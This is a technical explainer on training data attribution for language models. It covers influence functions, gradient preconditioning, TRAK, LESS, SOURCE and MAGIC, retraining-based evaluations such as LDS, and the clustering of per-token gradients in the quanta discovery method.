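An influence function divides each coordinate of one gradient by Λᵢⱼ + λ, where λ is the small constant introduced earlier. To get a feature vector for each example, a researcher divides each coordinate of both gradients by the square root instead:

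cᵢⱼ / √(Λᵢⱼ + λ)

Λᵢⱼ is the average square of the coordinate, so dividing by its square root gives every coordinate an average square of about 1, provided λ is small. No direction then dominates just because all gradients are large there. Dividing both gradients by Λᵢⱼ instead would make the average squares 1/Λᵢⱼ, and the flattest directions would dominate.

In the earlier example with curvatures of 100 and 1, the gradients (3,1) and (3,−1) have a cosine of 0.80. Dividing each coordinate by the square root of its curvature (10 and 1) gives (0.3,1) and (0.3,−1), which have a cosine of −0.83. A clustering method would group these examples before preconditioning and separate them afterwards.

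Preconditioning gives more weight to flat directions, which may contain mostly noise. A larger λ limits this effect by keeping coordinates with very low curvature small. In their accuracy tests, Liu and colleagues set λ to a tenth of the average curvature in each layer. Preconditioning can also make the cosine depend less on how the network is parameterized, though in practice some dependence remains.

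Liu and colleagues illustrate the change with a sentence about the maskray, a stingray "that feeds on caridean", which the model must complete with "shrimp". They scored each token in a training passage about the same fish. With plain dot products, the highest-scoring tokens included the end of "hunts" and two occurrences of "of". With EK-FAC, the scores concentrated on "of caridean", the phrase just before the answer. The result is encouraging, but they chose the example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often EK-FAC makes this difference.

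### TRAK and LESS

TRAK and LESS combine these steps into fixed recipes. *TRAK* (2023) starts by replacing the loss, −log p, with the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. The gradient of the loss equals the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by −(1 − p). Using the log-odds therefore removes the factor that makes gradients vanish once the model has learned an example. After random projection to a vector φ(z) of k numbers, the basic score for one model is

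TRAK(z, z') = (1 − p(z)) φ(z')ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(z)

Each row of Φ is the projected gradient of one training example. ΦᵀΦ serves as the curvature matrix and, at k × k, is small enough to invert directly. TRAK then averages over several models trained on different random subsets of the data.

Increasing the projection dimension k can make the scores worse. In the ablations in *TRAK*, the agreement between predicted and actual retraining results first rose with k and then fell. The paper suggests that a small projection acts as a regulariser, which keeps the scores from fitting noise. The best k was higher when TRAK averaged over more models.

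A projection can also be too small. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) proves, under certain statistical assumptions, that projecting from d dimensions to k can shrink the scores of truly influential examples by a factor of about k/d. Scores for unrelated examples shrink less, so the two become harder to tell apart. The usual guarantee for random projection doesn't rule this out, because it covers dot products, and TRAK also inverts a matrix built from the projected gradients.

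*LESS* corrects for the optimiser. Language models usually train with Adam, which keeps a running average m of past gradients and a running average v of their squares. It scales each weight's step by 1/√v. If one weight usually has gradients near 10 and another near 0.1, Adam still moves both by similar amounts, but the first weight would dominate a plain dot product. LESS therefore represents a candidate training example by the update that Adam would make after seeing it:

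Γ(z) = [β₁m + (1 − β₁)g(z)] / [√(β₂v + (1 − β₂)g(z)²) + ε]

All operations apply to each weight separately. The constants β₁ and β₂ are usually 0.9 and 0.999, and ε prevents division by zero. As *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026) explains, the target example keeps its plain gradient. Training takes no step on it, so the question is only how its loss responds when the weights move. After random projection of both vectors, the score is

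LESS(z, z') = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(Γᵢ(z), gᵢ(z'))

The sum runs over checkpoints saved after each epoch of the initial LoRA training. *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities* (2025) uses the same procedure. Taking the cosine at each checkpoint keeps the checkpoint with the largest gradients from dominating the sum.

This recipe suits ranking candidates for a target but is less suitable for clustering. A training example and a target example get different kinds of vector, so swapping them changes the score. Using Γ for every example would restore the symmetry, but two examples could then have similar Γ vectors even when their own gradients are unrelated, because the running average m is the same for all candidates at a checkpoint and has a weight of 0.9 in the numerator.

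The Adam step has to come before random projection, because Adam's division treats each weight separately and projection mixes the weights together. Liu and colleagues also offer a random mask, which compresses the gradient by keeping a random subset of its entries. Each kept entry still corresponds to an individual weight, so the Adam formula can be applied to the kept entries alone.

### Removing directions that most examples share

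Lee and colleagues wanted to use 50 reference problems with worked solutions to choose long mathematical solutions as training data for a particular exam or benchmark. But LESS chose much the same data for each of the five mathematics targets they gave it. On average, its selections of 10,000 examples for two different targets shared about 7,800 examples, compared with about 1,070 for two random selections from the same pool.

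They attributed this kind of overlap to the dominant shared directions described earlier. To find them, they narrowed the pool to 30,000 problems related to the target, subtracted the average gradient μ of these candidates and computed the principal components, the directions along which the remaining gradients vary most. Of the nearly 90% of the variance that the first 50 components held, the first alone accounted for 33–39 percentage points, depending on the target. DeGMatch removes both the average and these 50 components:

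ḡ = g − μ

g̃ = ḡ − UUᵀḡ

The columns of U are the 50 component directions. The same μ and U apply to the gradients of the target problems.

Subtracting the average gradient can reverse a comparison. If the average is (10,0), two examples with gradients (10,1) and (10,−1) have a cosine of 0.98 before the subtraction and −1 after it. The centred dot product measures how much more one example helps the other than an average candidate would, minus the same difference measured on the average candidate. It is therefore no longer a predicted change in loss.

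To check what the raw rankings depended on, Lee and colleagues replaced the references for AIME, an American mathematics competition, with solutions to other problems of similar length and loss. The ranking of the 30,000 candidates changed little, with a rank correlation of 0.86. After they removed the average and the top 50 components, the correlation fell to 0.28. Subtracting the average and removing either 50 random directions or the components ranked 51 to 100 left it at about 0.87. Statistically correcting for solution length, loss and gradient length lowered the correlation only to between 0.70 and 0.79, so these three properties don't fully account for the shared directions.

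The target-identification test checked whether the new rankings reflected the target. Lee and colleagues split each target's references into groups of ten and ranked the same candidates with each group. They then guessed each group's target by finding the target whose other groups gave the most similar rankings. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Gradients used for the ranking | Correct target |
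|---|---|
| Raw | 56% |
| Average removed | 57% |
| Top 50 components only | 56% |
| Average and top 50 components removed | 71% |

Removing between 5 and 150 components gave 66–82%, so the result doesn't depend on removing exactly 50. Removing only two lowered the figure to 44%.

Long solutions seem to make the problem worse. The average direction accounted for 1.6% of the squared gradient length for a set of ordinary instruction-following examples, 10.0% for short mathematical solutions and 43.8% for long ones. When Lee and colleagues cut the long solutions to their first 256 tokens, the share was 3%. It rose to 17% at 1,024 tokens and 42% at 4,096. Averaging over tokens would produce much of this increase, because it shrinks only the random part of a gradient. If the random parts of different tokens were independent, a share of 3% at 256 tokens would grow to about 11% at 1,024 and 33%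 at 4,096. The actual shares grew somewhat faster.

For its final selection, DeGMatch multiplies the average cosine similarity between a candidate's gradient and the five most similar target gradients by the length of the candidate gradient's projection onto the space spanned by the target gradients. This selection produced the benchmark average reported earlier, which was two points higher than the average from choosing the longest solutions.

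It is uncertain how much of this gain comes from removing the components. In a smaller experiment with 3,000 training examples, models averaged 34.00 on three years of AIME when Lee and colleagues removed only the average gradient, and 34.83 when they also removed 50 components. The sampling error for each year's exam was 0.8–1.2 points, and they trained with only one random seed. The comparison also appears to mix removing the components with adding gradient length. The 34.83 comes from the full method, which uses gradient length, but the scores behind the 34.00 are identical to those of a variant that ranks candidates by cosine alone. Between the two variants that use only the cosine, removing the components raised the average from 34.00 to 34.40.

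The removed directions may also carry useful information. Rankings based only on the top 50 components still identified the target 56% of the time, well above chance. These components held 78–89% of the squared length of the targets' centred gradients. The first two components tracked gradient length and solution length, but the strong result from selecting the longest solutions suggests that longer solutions can be better training data. Lee and colleagues accept that the shared directions may matter for training, but leave open which reasoning skills, if any, those directions represent. If nearly every solution taught a model to check its own work, for example, removing the shared directions could prevent a clustering method from detecting that skill.

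### What current libraries make feasible

Lee and colleagues needed 58.3 GPU-hours to compute compressed full gradients for their 93,733 mathematical solutions, which averaged about 6,000 tokens. For each new target, computing the gradients took at most 0.11 GPU-hours, and ranking the candidates took about five minutes on a CPU. Their version of LESS took about 200 GPU-hours because it used four checkpoints and an initial round of training. RDS+, which compares representations and needs no backward pass, took about 12 GPU-hours.

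Quirke and colleagues designed Bergson so that users can compute gradients once, save them to disk and search them repeatedly. According to the *Bergson Documentation*, users can also load gradients layer by layer and separate them by attention head. Storage is optional, because the library can score each training text against a fixed set of queries and then discard its gradient.

Liu and colleagues measured the speed of their library, dattri-LLM, on texts of 512 tokens using four H200 GPUs. With plain dot products of projected gradients, it processed 613 texts per second for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, 49.9 for one with 14 billion and 6.9 for one with 110 billion. With EK-FAC, the rates were 337, 38.6 and 5.6. At 5.6 texts per second, 100,000 texts would take about five hours.

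In the same benchmark, Bergson processed 24.6 texts per second on the 14-billion-parameter model with plain dot products. It ran out of memory with EK-FAC, though it used full-size curvature matrices while dattri-LLM used projected ones. Batch sizes also differed in some comparisons. On a smaller model with equal batch sizes, dattri-LLM took 41 seconds to score 1,024 texts with projected dot products, and Bergson took 39.

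Liu and colleagues also measured how compression affects accuracy. They trained three models on 512 short texts, then retrained them with one text left out, for each of 50 texts, and recorded how the loss changed on 64 other texts. The table gives the average rank correlation between these changes and the EK-FAC scores, and the time needed to compute the scores on one B200 GPU.

| Model | Full gradients | Projected to 64 × 64 per layer |
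|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.664 in 17 seconds | 0.699 in 15 seconds |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.434 in 447 seconds | 0.420 in 50 seconds |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 0.402 in 3,444 seconds | 0.303 in 126 seconds |

Projection made little difference to the correlation for the two smaller models. For the largest model, it made the calculation 27 times faster but lowered the correlation by a quarter.

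## Does gradient similarity predict the effect of training on an example?

A gradient score predicts the effect of training on an example, so researchers can check it by retraining. Liu and colleagues retrained with one text left out at a time. Other studies retrain on random subsets of the data, and some instead test the scores on a practical task, such as finding the source of a fact.

### Retraining tests

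Leave-one-out retraining follows directly from the definition of influence, but its results are noisy. Two runs on the same data end with different weights if they start from different random numbers or use the examples in a different order. Suppose removing an example raises the test loss by 0.001, and the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05. Just shrinking the standard error of the comparison to the size of the effect would take 5,000 runs with the example and 5,000 without it. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that the correlation with retraining dropped sharply for every method tested when only one example was removed.

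They rely mainly on the linear datamodeling score (LDS), a test they took from *TRAK*:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, each containing, say, half of the examples.
2. Train a new model on each subset several times, and average the models' outputs on a test example.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of its members.
4. Compute the Spearman correlation between predicted and actual outputs, which compares only their ranks.

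The final score is the average over many test examples. As a small example, suppose the training examples A, B, C and D have scores of 4, 3, 1 and −2, where a positive score predicts a higher output for the correct answer. Retraining on four pairs gives these results:

| Subset | Predicted sum | Actual output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 7 | 2.0 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2.3 | 2 | 1 |
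| B, D | 1 | 0.4 | 3 | 4 |
| C, D | −1 | 0.9 | 4 | 3 |

Each rank is off by one, so the squared differences add up to 4. For M subsets without ties, the Spearman correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(M(M² − 1)), which here is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 would not change the correlation, so a method can have a high LDS and still be badly wrong about the size of every effect.

A high LDS also doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked examples matter, because each prediction is the sum of scores over a large part of the training set. Bae and colleagues therefore added a removal test. They took 100 test examples that the model classified correctly, removed the highest-ranked training examples for each one, and retrained to see whether the model then misclassified it. Both tests take a lot of compute. For one GPT-2 model with about 120 million parameters, computing the LDS required 500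 rounds of fine-tuning, five on each of 100 subsets.

Task tests take less compute, but a method can pass one without predicting the effect of training. For instance, gradient lengths alone were enough to find wrong labels in CIFAR-10.

### The fragility debate

An early dispute over influence functions was partly about which test to use. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi tested them on image classifiers ranging from small networks to ResNet-50, a deep network that they ran on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones. Their quality also depended on the architecture, on which test examples were chosen, and on weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small.

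In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae and colleagues explain that Basu and colleagues considered measuring an example's true effect by continuing training from the finished weights without it, instead of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues object that the extra steps can change the model by themselves. Suppose further training would lower a test loss by 0.020 with the example and by 0.019 without it. This method would measure a change of 0.019, although the example accounts for only 0.001. They also argue that the formula used for neural networks answers a different question from retraining, namely the linearised one described earlier.

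*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the metrics and procedures behind the original result, beginning by verifying influence functions on models that meet the convexity assumption. Bae and colleagues later ran a similar check on linear and logistic regression, computing the exact minimum with and without the removed data. Influence functions correlated highly with the true changes, even for a single example. The formula therefore works where its assumptions hold, but its estimates for neural networks remain weak, including on the LDS.

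Li, Zhao and colleagues studied this question in language models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024). They proposed scoring a training text by how closely the model's internal representation of it matches that of the test case, which has since become a standard alternative to using gradients.

### From one step to a whole run

The dot product of two gradients predicts the effect of a training step immediately after that step. It may not predict the effect on the finished model, because many steps follow and each depends on the weights produced by earlier steps.

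Suppose a step on example z moves the weights by −ηg(z). To first order, the next step multiplies this displacement by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix and H is the Hessian for the next batch. Along a direction with curvature h, each later step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηh. After 50 later steps with a learning rate of 0.1, 0.5% of the displacement remains if the curvature is 1, and all of it remains if the curvature is 0. If the curvature is −1, which is possible because the loss of a neural network is not convex, the displacement becomes 117 times larger. The same dot product can therefore precede an effect that lasts or one that disappears, and an example may affect the final model more if the step on it comes late in training.

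With ordinary gradient descent, the first-order contribution of a step on z to the final test loss is

−ηₜ gₜ(z)·Δₜ₊₁

where Δₜ₊₁ is the derivative of the final test loss with respect to the weights just after that step. TracIn uses the same training gradient but pairs it with the test example's gradient at the checkpoint, which leaves out everything that happens afterwards. Computing Δ means differentiating backwards through the rest of training, a procedure known as unrolled differentiation. With Adam, the calculation also has to follow the optimiser's running averages, because a step on z alters those averages and so changes the size of later steps on other examples.

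Influence functions avoid this work by assuming that training has reached a minimum, whereas unrolling, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes, doesn't require convergence. Its drawback is that the exact calculation needs every intermediate state of the model. SOURCE, the method of Bae and colleagues, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and curvature as constant within each. For a segment of K steps, it multiplies the part of z's gradient along a direction with curvature h by approximately

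[1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ] / h

With η = 0.1 and K = 50, this factor is 0.995 when h = 1 and 4.88 when h = 0.01. An influence function without damping would use 1/h, which gives 1 and 100. TracIn, which adds up the steps without correcting for curvature, would give ηK = 5 in both cases. SOURCE therefore behaves like an influence function in directions of high curvature and like TracIn in directions of low curvature, where 50 steps are far too few to reach the minimum.

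The table gives LDS values for a three-layer network trained on about a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each subset contained half of the training data. The last column combines scores from ten separately trained models.

| Method | One model | Ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of representations | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| TracIn | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
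| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

On this test, summed dot products follow the results of retraining only weakly, though better than representations do. Bae and colleagues also trained for only three epochs on a version of the dataset with 30% of the labels randomly changed. Influence functions did worse than TracIn in this setting, as expected far from a minimum, and SOURCE still did best. SOURCE also did well when a model was trained on two datasets in sequence and its final behaviour had to be traced to the first. Influence functions can't separate the two stages of training. SOURCE used six checkpoints and about six times as much computation as influence functions with EK-FAC.

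### Exact derivatives and group effects

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative exactly. It works backwards through training, reloading the model's state and the batch at each step, and adds up each example's contribution. It fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so it estimates how that particular run would have ended with different training data.

They then removed random sets of 1% of the examples and retrained. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, MAGIC reached an LDS of 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned with LoRA, it reached 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, whereas the other two were off by orders of magnitude.

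These scores aren't comparable with SOURCE's 0.46, which comes from removing half of the data and averaging over random seeds. But they show that first-order information can almost perfectly predict the effect of removing a little data on a given training run. Most of the error in the methods that use less compute must then come from how they approximate the derivative.

MAGIC became less accurate as the share of examples removed grew to 20%. Like the other methods, it predicts the effect of removing a group by adding up the individual effects, which fails when the examples interact. As with the duplicated document described earlier, each example can have an exact score near zero even though removing the whole group matters.

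*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) points out that one such derivative is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data. But each test example needs its own derivative, which takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Comparing 10,000 examples with one another would take as much compute as 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, so MAGIC can't replace checkpoint gradients for clustering. It also requires the result of training to vary smoothly with the weight given to each example, and many standard training procedures don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary training steps first can fix this, but the method then can't measure the influence of the data used in those steps.

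### Gradients against cheaper methods

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on tasks people might use them for. The baselines that needed less compute included representation similarity and BM25, a search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

Fact tracing means finding the training texts that support a given statement. Jiao and colleagues argue that two earlier benchmarks, by Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) and by Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2025), strongly favoured word matching because the supporting texts tended to repeat the statement's words. BM25, a word-matching method, often beat gradient methods on these benchmarks. To remove the overlap, Jiao and colleagues replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft, so that models learned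 false facts. The table gives the share of supporting texts that each method placed in its top 50.

| Method | Pythia, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.305 | 0.236 | 0.313 |
| Similarity of representations | 0.376 | 0.552 | 0.625 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.466 | 0.465 | 0.226 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.493 | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| LESS | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.491 |

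Gradients clearly beat word matching, except for the dot product on the largest model. Their lead over representations was substantial for Pythia, small for the smaller Llama and almost zero for the larger one. The dot product did far worse on the larger Llama than on the smaller one, which also shows how much the results depend on scaling gradients to length 1. As a further check, Jiao and colleagues retrained models without the texts that attribution methods had ranked highest, and found the largest changes in the models' factual predictions.

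Gradients did less well at finding unsafe training data. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and scored each method's ranking by average precision, where 1 is perfect. On the eight-billion-parameter model, gradient cosine scored 0.567, LESS 0.627 and representations 0.989. When they added conversations in which the assistant refuses a harmful request, these scores fell to 0.442, 0.372 and 0.585, while the score of Llama-Guard-3-8B, a dedicated safety classifier, fell only from 0.782 to 0.766. A refusal and a compliant answer should push the model in opposite directions, so a score that predicted the effect of training should distinguish them. The attribution methods instead confused conversations with similar styles.

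Gradients also showed no clear advantage for choosing training data. Jiao and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on data selected for each of three benchmarks separately. The average scores were 61.8 for random selection, 60.6 for gradient cosine, 61.2 for LESS and 63.0 for RDS+. Three random selections differed by up to 1.5 points on a single benchmark, so the gradient methods may be no worse than random selection, but their extra computation produced no measurable gain. When used to select pretraining data for a one-billion-parameter model, gradient cosine and BM25 scored almost the same after 10,000 steps (47.56 and 47.49), although gradient cosine took 11 times as much computation.

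Representations did well on these tasks but almost completely failed to predict the effect of retraining on FashionMNIST. The models and data differ, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, a method can score well on a task with human-made labels by finding texts of the right kind, whether or not those texts caused the behaviour.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* comes closer to a causal test while still requiring little compute. Its experiments used two GPT-2-style models trained from scratch, one on 230 million tokens of Wikipedia abstracts and one on two million tokens of older books. For each generated text, each attribution method selected the training passages it ranked highest. The test then updated the model with one gradient step on those passages and measured the absolute percentage change in the probability of the generated text.

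| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 10 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.6 | 8.8 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
| BM25 | 159.1 | 57.0 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| TrackStar (projected gradients) | 3.9 | 8.9 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| Gecko (text embeddings) | 43.5 | 29.9 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| Bidirectional optimisation | 133.8 | 77.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

On Wikipedia, where the generated text often repeated a training passage, BM25 found the most influential single passage. For example, the model described ancient Rome as "centered on the city of Rome", and the passage that bidirectional optimisation ranked first contained that exact phrase. A passage can share wording with an output because the model learned the wording from it, so word overlap is sometimes a useful clue. For the books, where the aim was to trace style, bidirectional optimisation did much better with larger groups of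 passages.

The comparison has two weaknesses. TrackStar ran without one of its curvature corrections, and the test favours the bidirectional method. Because the dot product is symmetric, that method ranks passages by nearly the same quantity that the test measures. A small retraining check supports the ranking more directly. For each of four outputs, retraining the book model without the top 20, 50 or 100 passages raised the loss more when bidirectional optimisation chose the passages than when BM25, TrackStar or Gecko did. Four outputs are too few to show how reliable the method is.

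### How far the methods agree

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with one another but did not test which was right. They fine-tuned seven models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets and scored 1,000 documents for each combination of model and dataset. They measured whether two methods treat the same documents as similar to one another, whether their scores rank the training documents in the same order, and whether one method's scores can predict which of two random documents the other ranks higher.

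Methods from different families agreed little. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. The only pair from different families that predicted each other's choices more than 65% of the time was word matching and embeddings, where guessing gives 50%. The pattern was similar across model sizes. Filtering a large dataset by embeddings before computing gradients may therefore discard documents that the gradient method would have ranked highly.

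Plain gradients and gradients corrected with the inverse Hessian identified much the same documents as similar, and the selections made with one predicted those made with the other well, but the rank correlation between their scores was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that two methods can agree on pairs of documents but not on the overall ranking.

A simpler explanation is that the prediction test fits a separate weight for each test document, and that weight can be negative, so two exactly reversed rankings would count as perfectly predictable. Without ties, the accuracy for one test document is about (1 + |τ|)/2, where τ is Kendall's rank correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. An accuracy of 75% thus means a τ of about +0.5 or −0.5. If the accuracy is high and the average correlation is near zero, the two rankings must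 agree for some test documents and run in opposite directions for others. This matters for causal claims because the sign of a score is supposed to indicate whether an example helped or hurt.

### What a high score says about cause

A large positive dot product between two examples' gradients at a checkpoint supports the narrow causal claim that a small gradient step on one example, taken from those weights, would lower the loss on the other. It doesn't establish that the first example helped produce the finished model, because training may have used that example at quite different weights, or later training may have undone the effect. A high cosine supports even less, because it doesn't indicate how large the change would be.

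Retraining tests whether the finished model depends on an example. To test a cluster of examples, researchers can remove all its members, retrain with several random seeds, and compare the results with models retrained without the same number of examples chosen at random or by BM25. If the behaviour weakens most when the cluster is removed, its members jointly contributed to that behaviour, even if removing any one of them would have changed nothing.

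## Clustering the gradients of single predicted tokens

The practice of clustering language-model gradients to find skills comes largely from one experiment on a very small model. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) computed the gradient for each of 10,000 next-token predictions and sorted the predictions into 400 groups. They named the method Quanta Discovery from Gradients (QDG), after the theory of learning that motivated it.

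### The quantization hypothesis

As language models grow, their average loss falls smoothly, following a power law. Yet some abilities seem to appear suddenly at a certain size. To reconcile the two, Michaud and colleagues propose that knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or a basic skill, and a model has either learned it or not. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first. The last part of the hypothesis is that the frequency of use follows a power law, so the kth most useful quantum helps with a share of predictions

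pₖ ∝ k^−(α+1)

where α is a positive constant. Suppose every prediction needs only one quantum, and learning that quantum lowers the loss on those predictions by a fixed amount. A model with the first n quanta still pays the extra loss whenever a prediction needs a later one. If Lₙ is its average loss and L_∞ is the loss of a model that has learned every quantum, then

Lₙ − L_∞ ∝ Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ pₖ ∝ n^−α

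If each quantum takes up the same number of weights, n grows in proportion to model size, and the extra loss falls as model size to the power −α. A smooth curve can therefore be the average of many sudden improvements.

Michaud and colleagues built an artificial dataset in which this happens. Each input has 500 control bits, exactly one of which is on, and 100 data bits. The control bit that is on selects three of the data bits, and the network has to work out whether their sum is odd or even. Some control bits come up far more often than others, following a power law. Networks learned each of the 500 tasks suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. The hypothesis could therefore explain scaling, but language may not have the same structure.

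To look for it in language, they compared the loss on individual tokens across the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text. For some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size, but more often it improved at several sizes. Borrowing from genetics, they call a prediction monogenic if it relies on one quantum and polygenic if it relies on several. Most tokens appeared to be polygenic. In the interview *Eric Michaud on Scaling, Grokking and Quantum Interpretability*, Michaud said the sharp drops seemed to involve facts more often.

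Using these labels assumes that the hypothesis is true. A gradual improvement might instead mean that there are no discrete units, and a sharp drop might be noise, since Michaud and colleagues trained only one model of each size.

### From gradients to clusters

QDG rests on a simple argument. If a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, changing the weights in that module should affect both losses. The two gradients should then have similar, non-zero entries for those weights, and entries near zero for modules that neither prediction uses. If the predictions use different modules, their gradients should hardly overlap. Michaud and colleagues therefore treat gradient similarity as a stand-in for "mechanistic similarity" and proceed as follows:

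1. Choose predictions that the model gets right with confidence. They took 10,000 tokens from the test portion of The Pile, a large text collection, each with a loss below 0.1 nats. This means that the model gave the correct token a probability above about 0.905.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on each token separately, and join the gradients from all the attention and feed-forward layers into one vector.
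3. Scale each vector to length 1.
4. Take the dot product of every pair of vectors, which gives a 10,000 × 10,000 matrix of cosines, C.
5. Convert each cosine to an angular similarity, Ĉᵢⱼ = 1 − arccos(Cᵢⱼ)/π.
6. Apply spectral clustering to Ĉ, with the number of clusters set to 400.

The model was the smallest in the Pythia family, with 19 million weights outside its embedding layers. Michaud and colleagues left out the gradients of the embedding and output layers because these are very large and may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. They chose low-loss tokens because a model that can't predict a token has no working mechanism that the token could share with others, and because they suspected that easy predictions were more likely to be monogenic.

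Step 5 converts the angle between two gradients into a similarity between 0 and 1. Gradients that point the same way get 1, and opposite gradients get 0. A cosine of 0.5 (an angle of 60°) becomes 0.67. Two unrelated predictions, whose gradients are orthogonal, still get 0.5.

Spectral clustering treats the tokens as points in a network, joined by links whose strengths are the similarities. It looks for a way to cut the network into groups while cutting as little link strength as possible, relative to the total strength of each group's links. Checking every possible division would take far too long, so the method solves an easier problem using the matrix

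L = I − D^(−1/2) Ĉ D^(−1/2)

where I is the identity matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that holds each token's total link strength. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues assign one number to each token, and strongly linked tokens get similar numbers. For 400 clusters, the method normally takes 400 of these eigenvectors, which gives each token 400 coordinates. An ordinary clustering algorithm, k-means, then groups the tokens by these coordinates. It assigns each token to the nearest of 400 centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until the groups settle.

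Suppose there are four tokens. The first two have a similarity of 0.9, as do the last two, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.5. The first eigenvector gives all four tokens the same value. The second is (1, 1, −1, −1), up to a constant, and separates the two pairs. The background similarity of 0.5 affects all the tokens equally, so it ends up in the first eigenvector and doesn't hide the groups.

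The user has to choose the number of clusters, and the method assigns every token to one of them, even if its gradient resembles no other. In the interview, Michaud called some of the clusters junk and suggested that perhaps 200 might be usable.

### Memory and computation

At four bytes per number, 10,000 gradients with 19 million entries each take up 760 GB, more than nine times the memory of the 80 GB graphics card that Michaud and colleagues used. The similarity matrix has 100 million entries and takes up only 0.4 GB. Spectral clustering needs only the matrix, so a program can compute the gradients in blocks, fill in the matching part of the matrix and discard the gradients, though it must compute some of them more than once. Building the matrix took a few hours.

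Both the model and the sample are hard to enlarge. Gradients grow with the model, and a similarity matrix for a million tokens would take up 4,000 GB. Random projection solves the first problem, since reducing each gradient to 8,192 numbers would shrink the original 760 GB to 0.33 GB. But it doesn't reduce the number of pairs, which grows with the square of the number of tokens.

### What the clusters contain

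Many of the clusters have an obvious theme. The table describes some from the Pythia model and some from a second run on TinyStories-33M, a model trained on simple children's stories. For that run, Michaud and colleagues allowed a higher loss of up to 1 bit (a probability of at least 0.5 for the correct token).

| Model | Context | Predicted token |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia | A numbered list or other numerical sequence | The next number |
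| Pythia | Text with lines of limited length | A line break |
| Pythia | The day of the month in a date | A comma |
| Pythia | The first year of a decade, such as "1980" | "s" |
| Pythia | A property name in CSS, the code that styles web pages | A colon |
| TinyStories | "Once upon a" | "time" |
| TinyStories | An opening phrase such as "A few moments later" | A comma |
| TinyStories | A sentence about an object mentioned earlier | The noun for that object |

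The most striking cluster contains numerical sequences, including a track list of Venezuelan songs, the table of contents of a religious book, a scale for grading tooth decay, and a list of computer codes that continues from 0x0e to 0x0f. The subjects are unrelated and the correct tokens differ, but in each case the model has to continue a count.

The line-break cluster also covers very different texts, including a court ruling, instructions for a calculator and a software licence. Michaud argues that the model has to count the length of earlier lines to predict where the next one will end. That is a plausible account of what the task requires, but the clustering doesn't show how the model does it.

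### Shared skill or shared token?

Most clusters contain predictions of only one token. Michaud and colleagues looked through the clusters and concluded that the examples in each usually shared a coherent reason for the prediction as well as the token. They did not compare the clusters with groups formed by output token alone.

Sharing a correct token makes two predictions' gradients more similar, even when the output layer's own gradient is left out. The error that reaches the other layers has passed back through the output layer, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Raising the probability of the correct token means moving the model's internal state towards that token's vector and away from those of the alternatives. Suppose all these vectors are orthogonal and equally long. If two predictions have the same correct token but different wrong alternatives, the errors passed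 back from the output layer have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. If the correct tokens differ too, the similarity is zero.

But the output token can't be the whole explanation. In the interview, Michaud mentions one cluster of commas after the word "however" and another of commas in dates, so something about the context must separate them.

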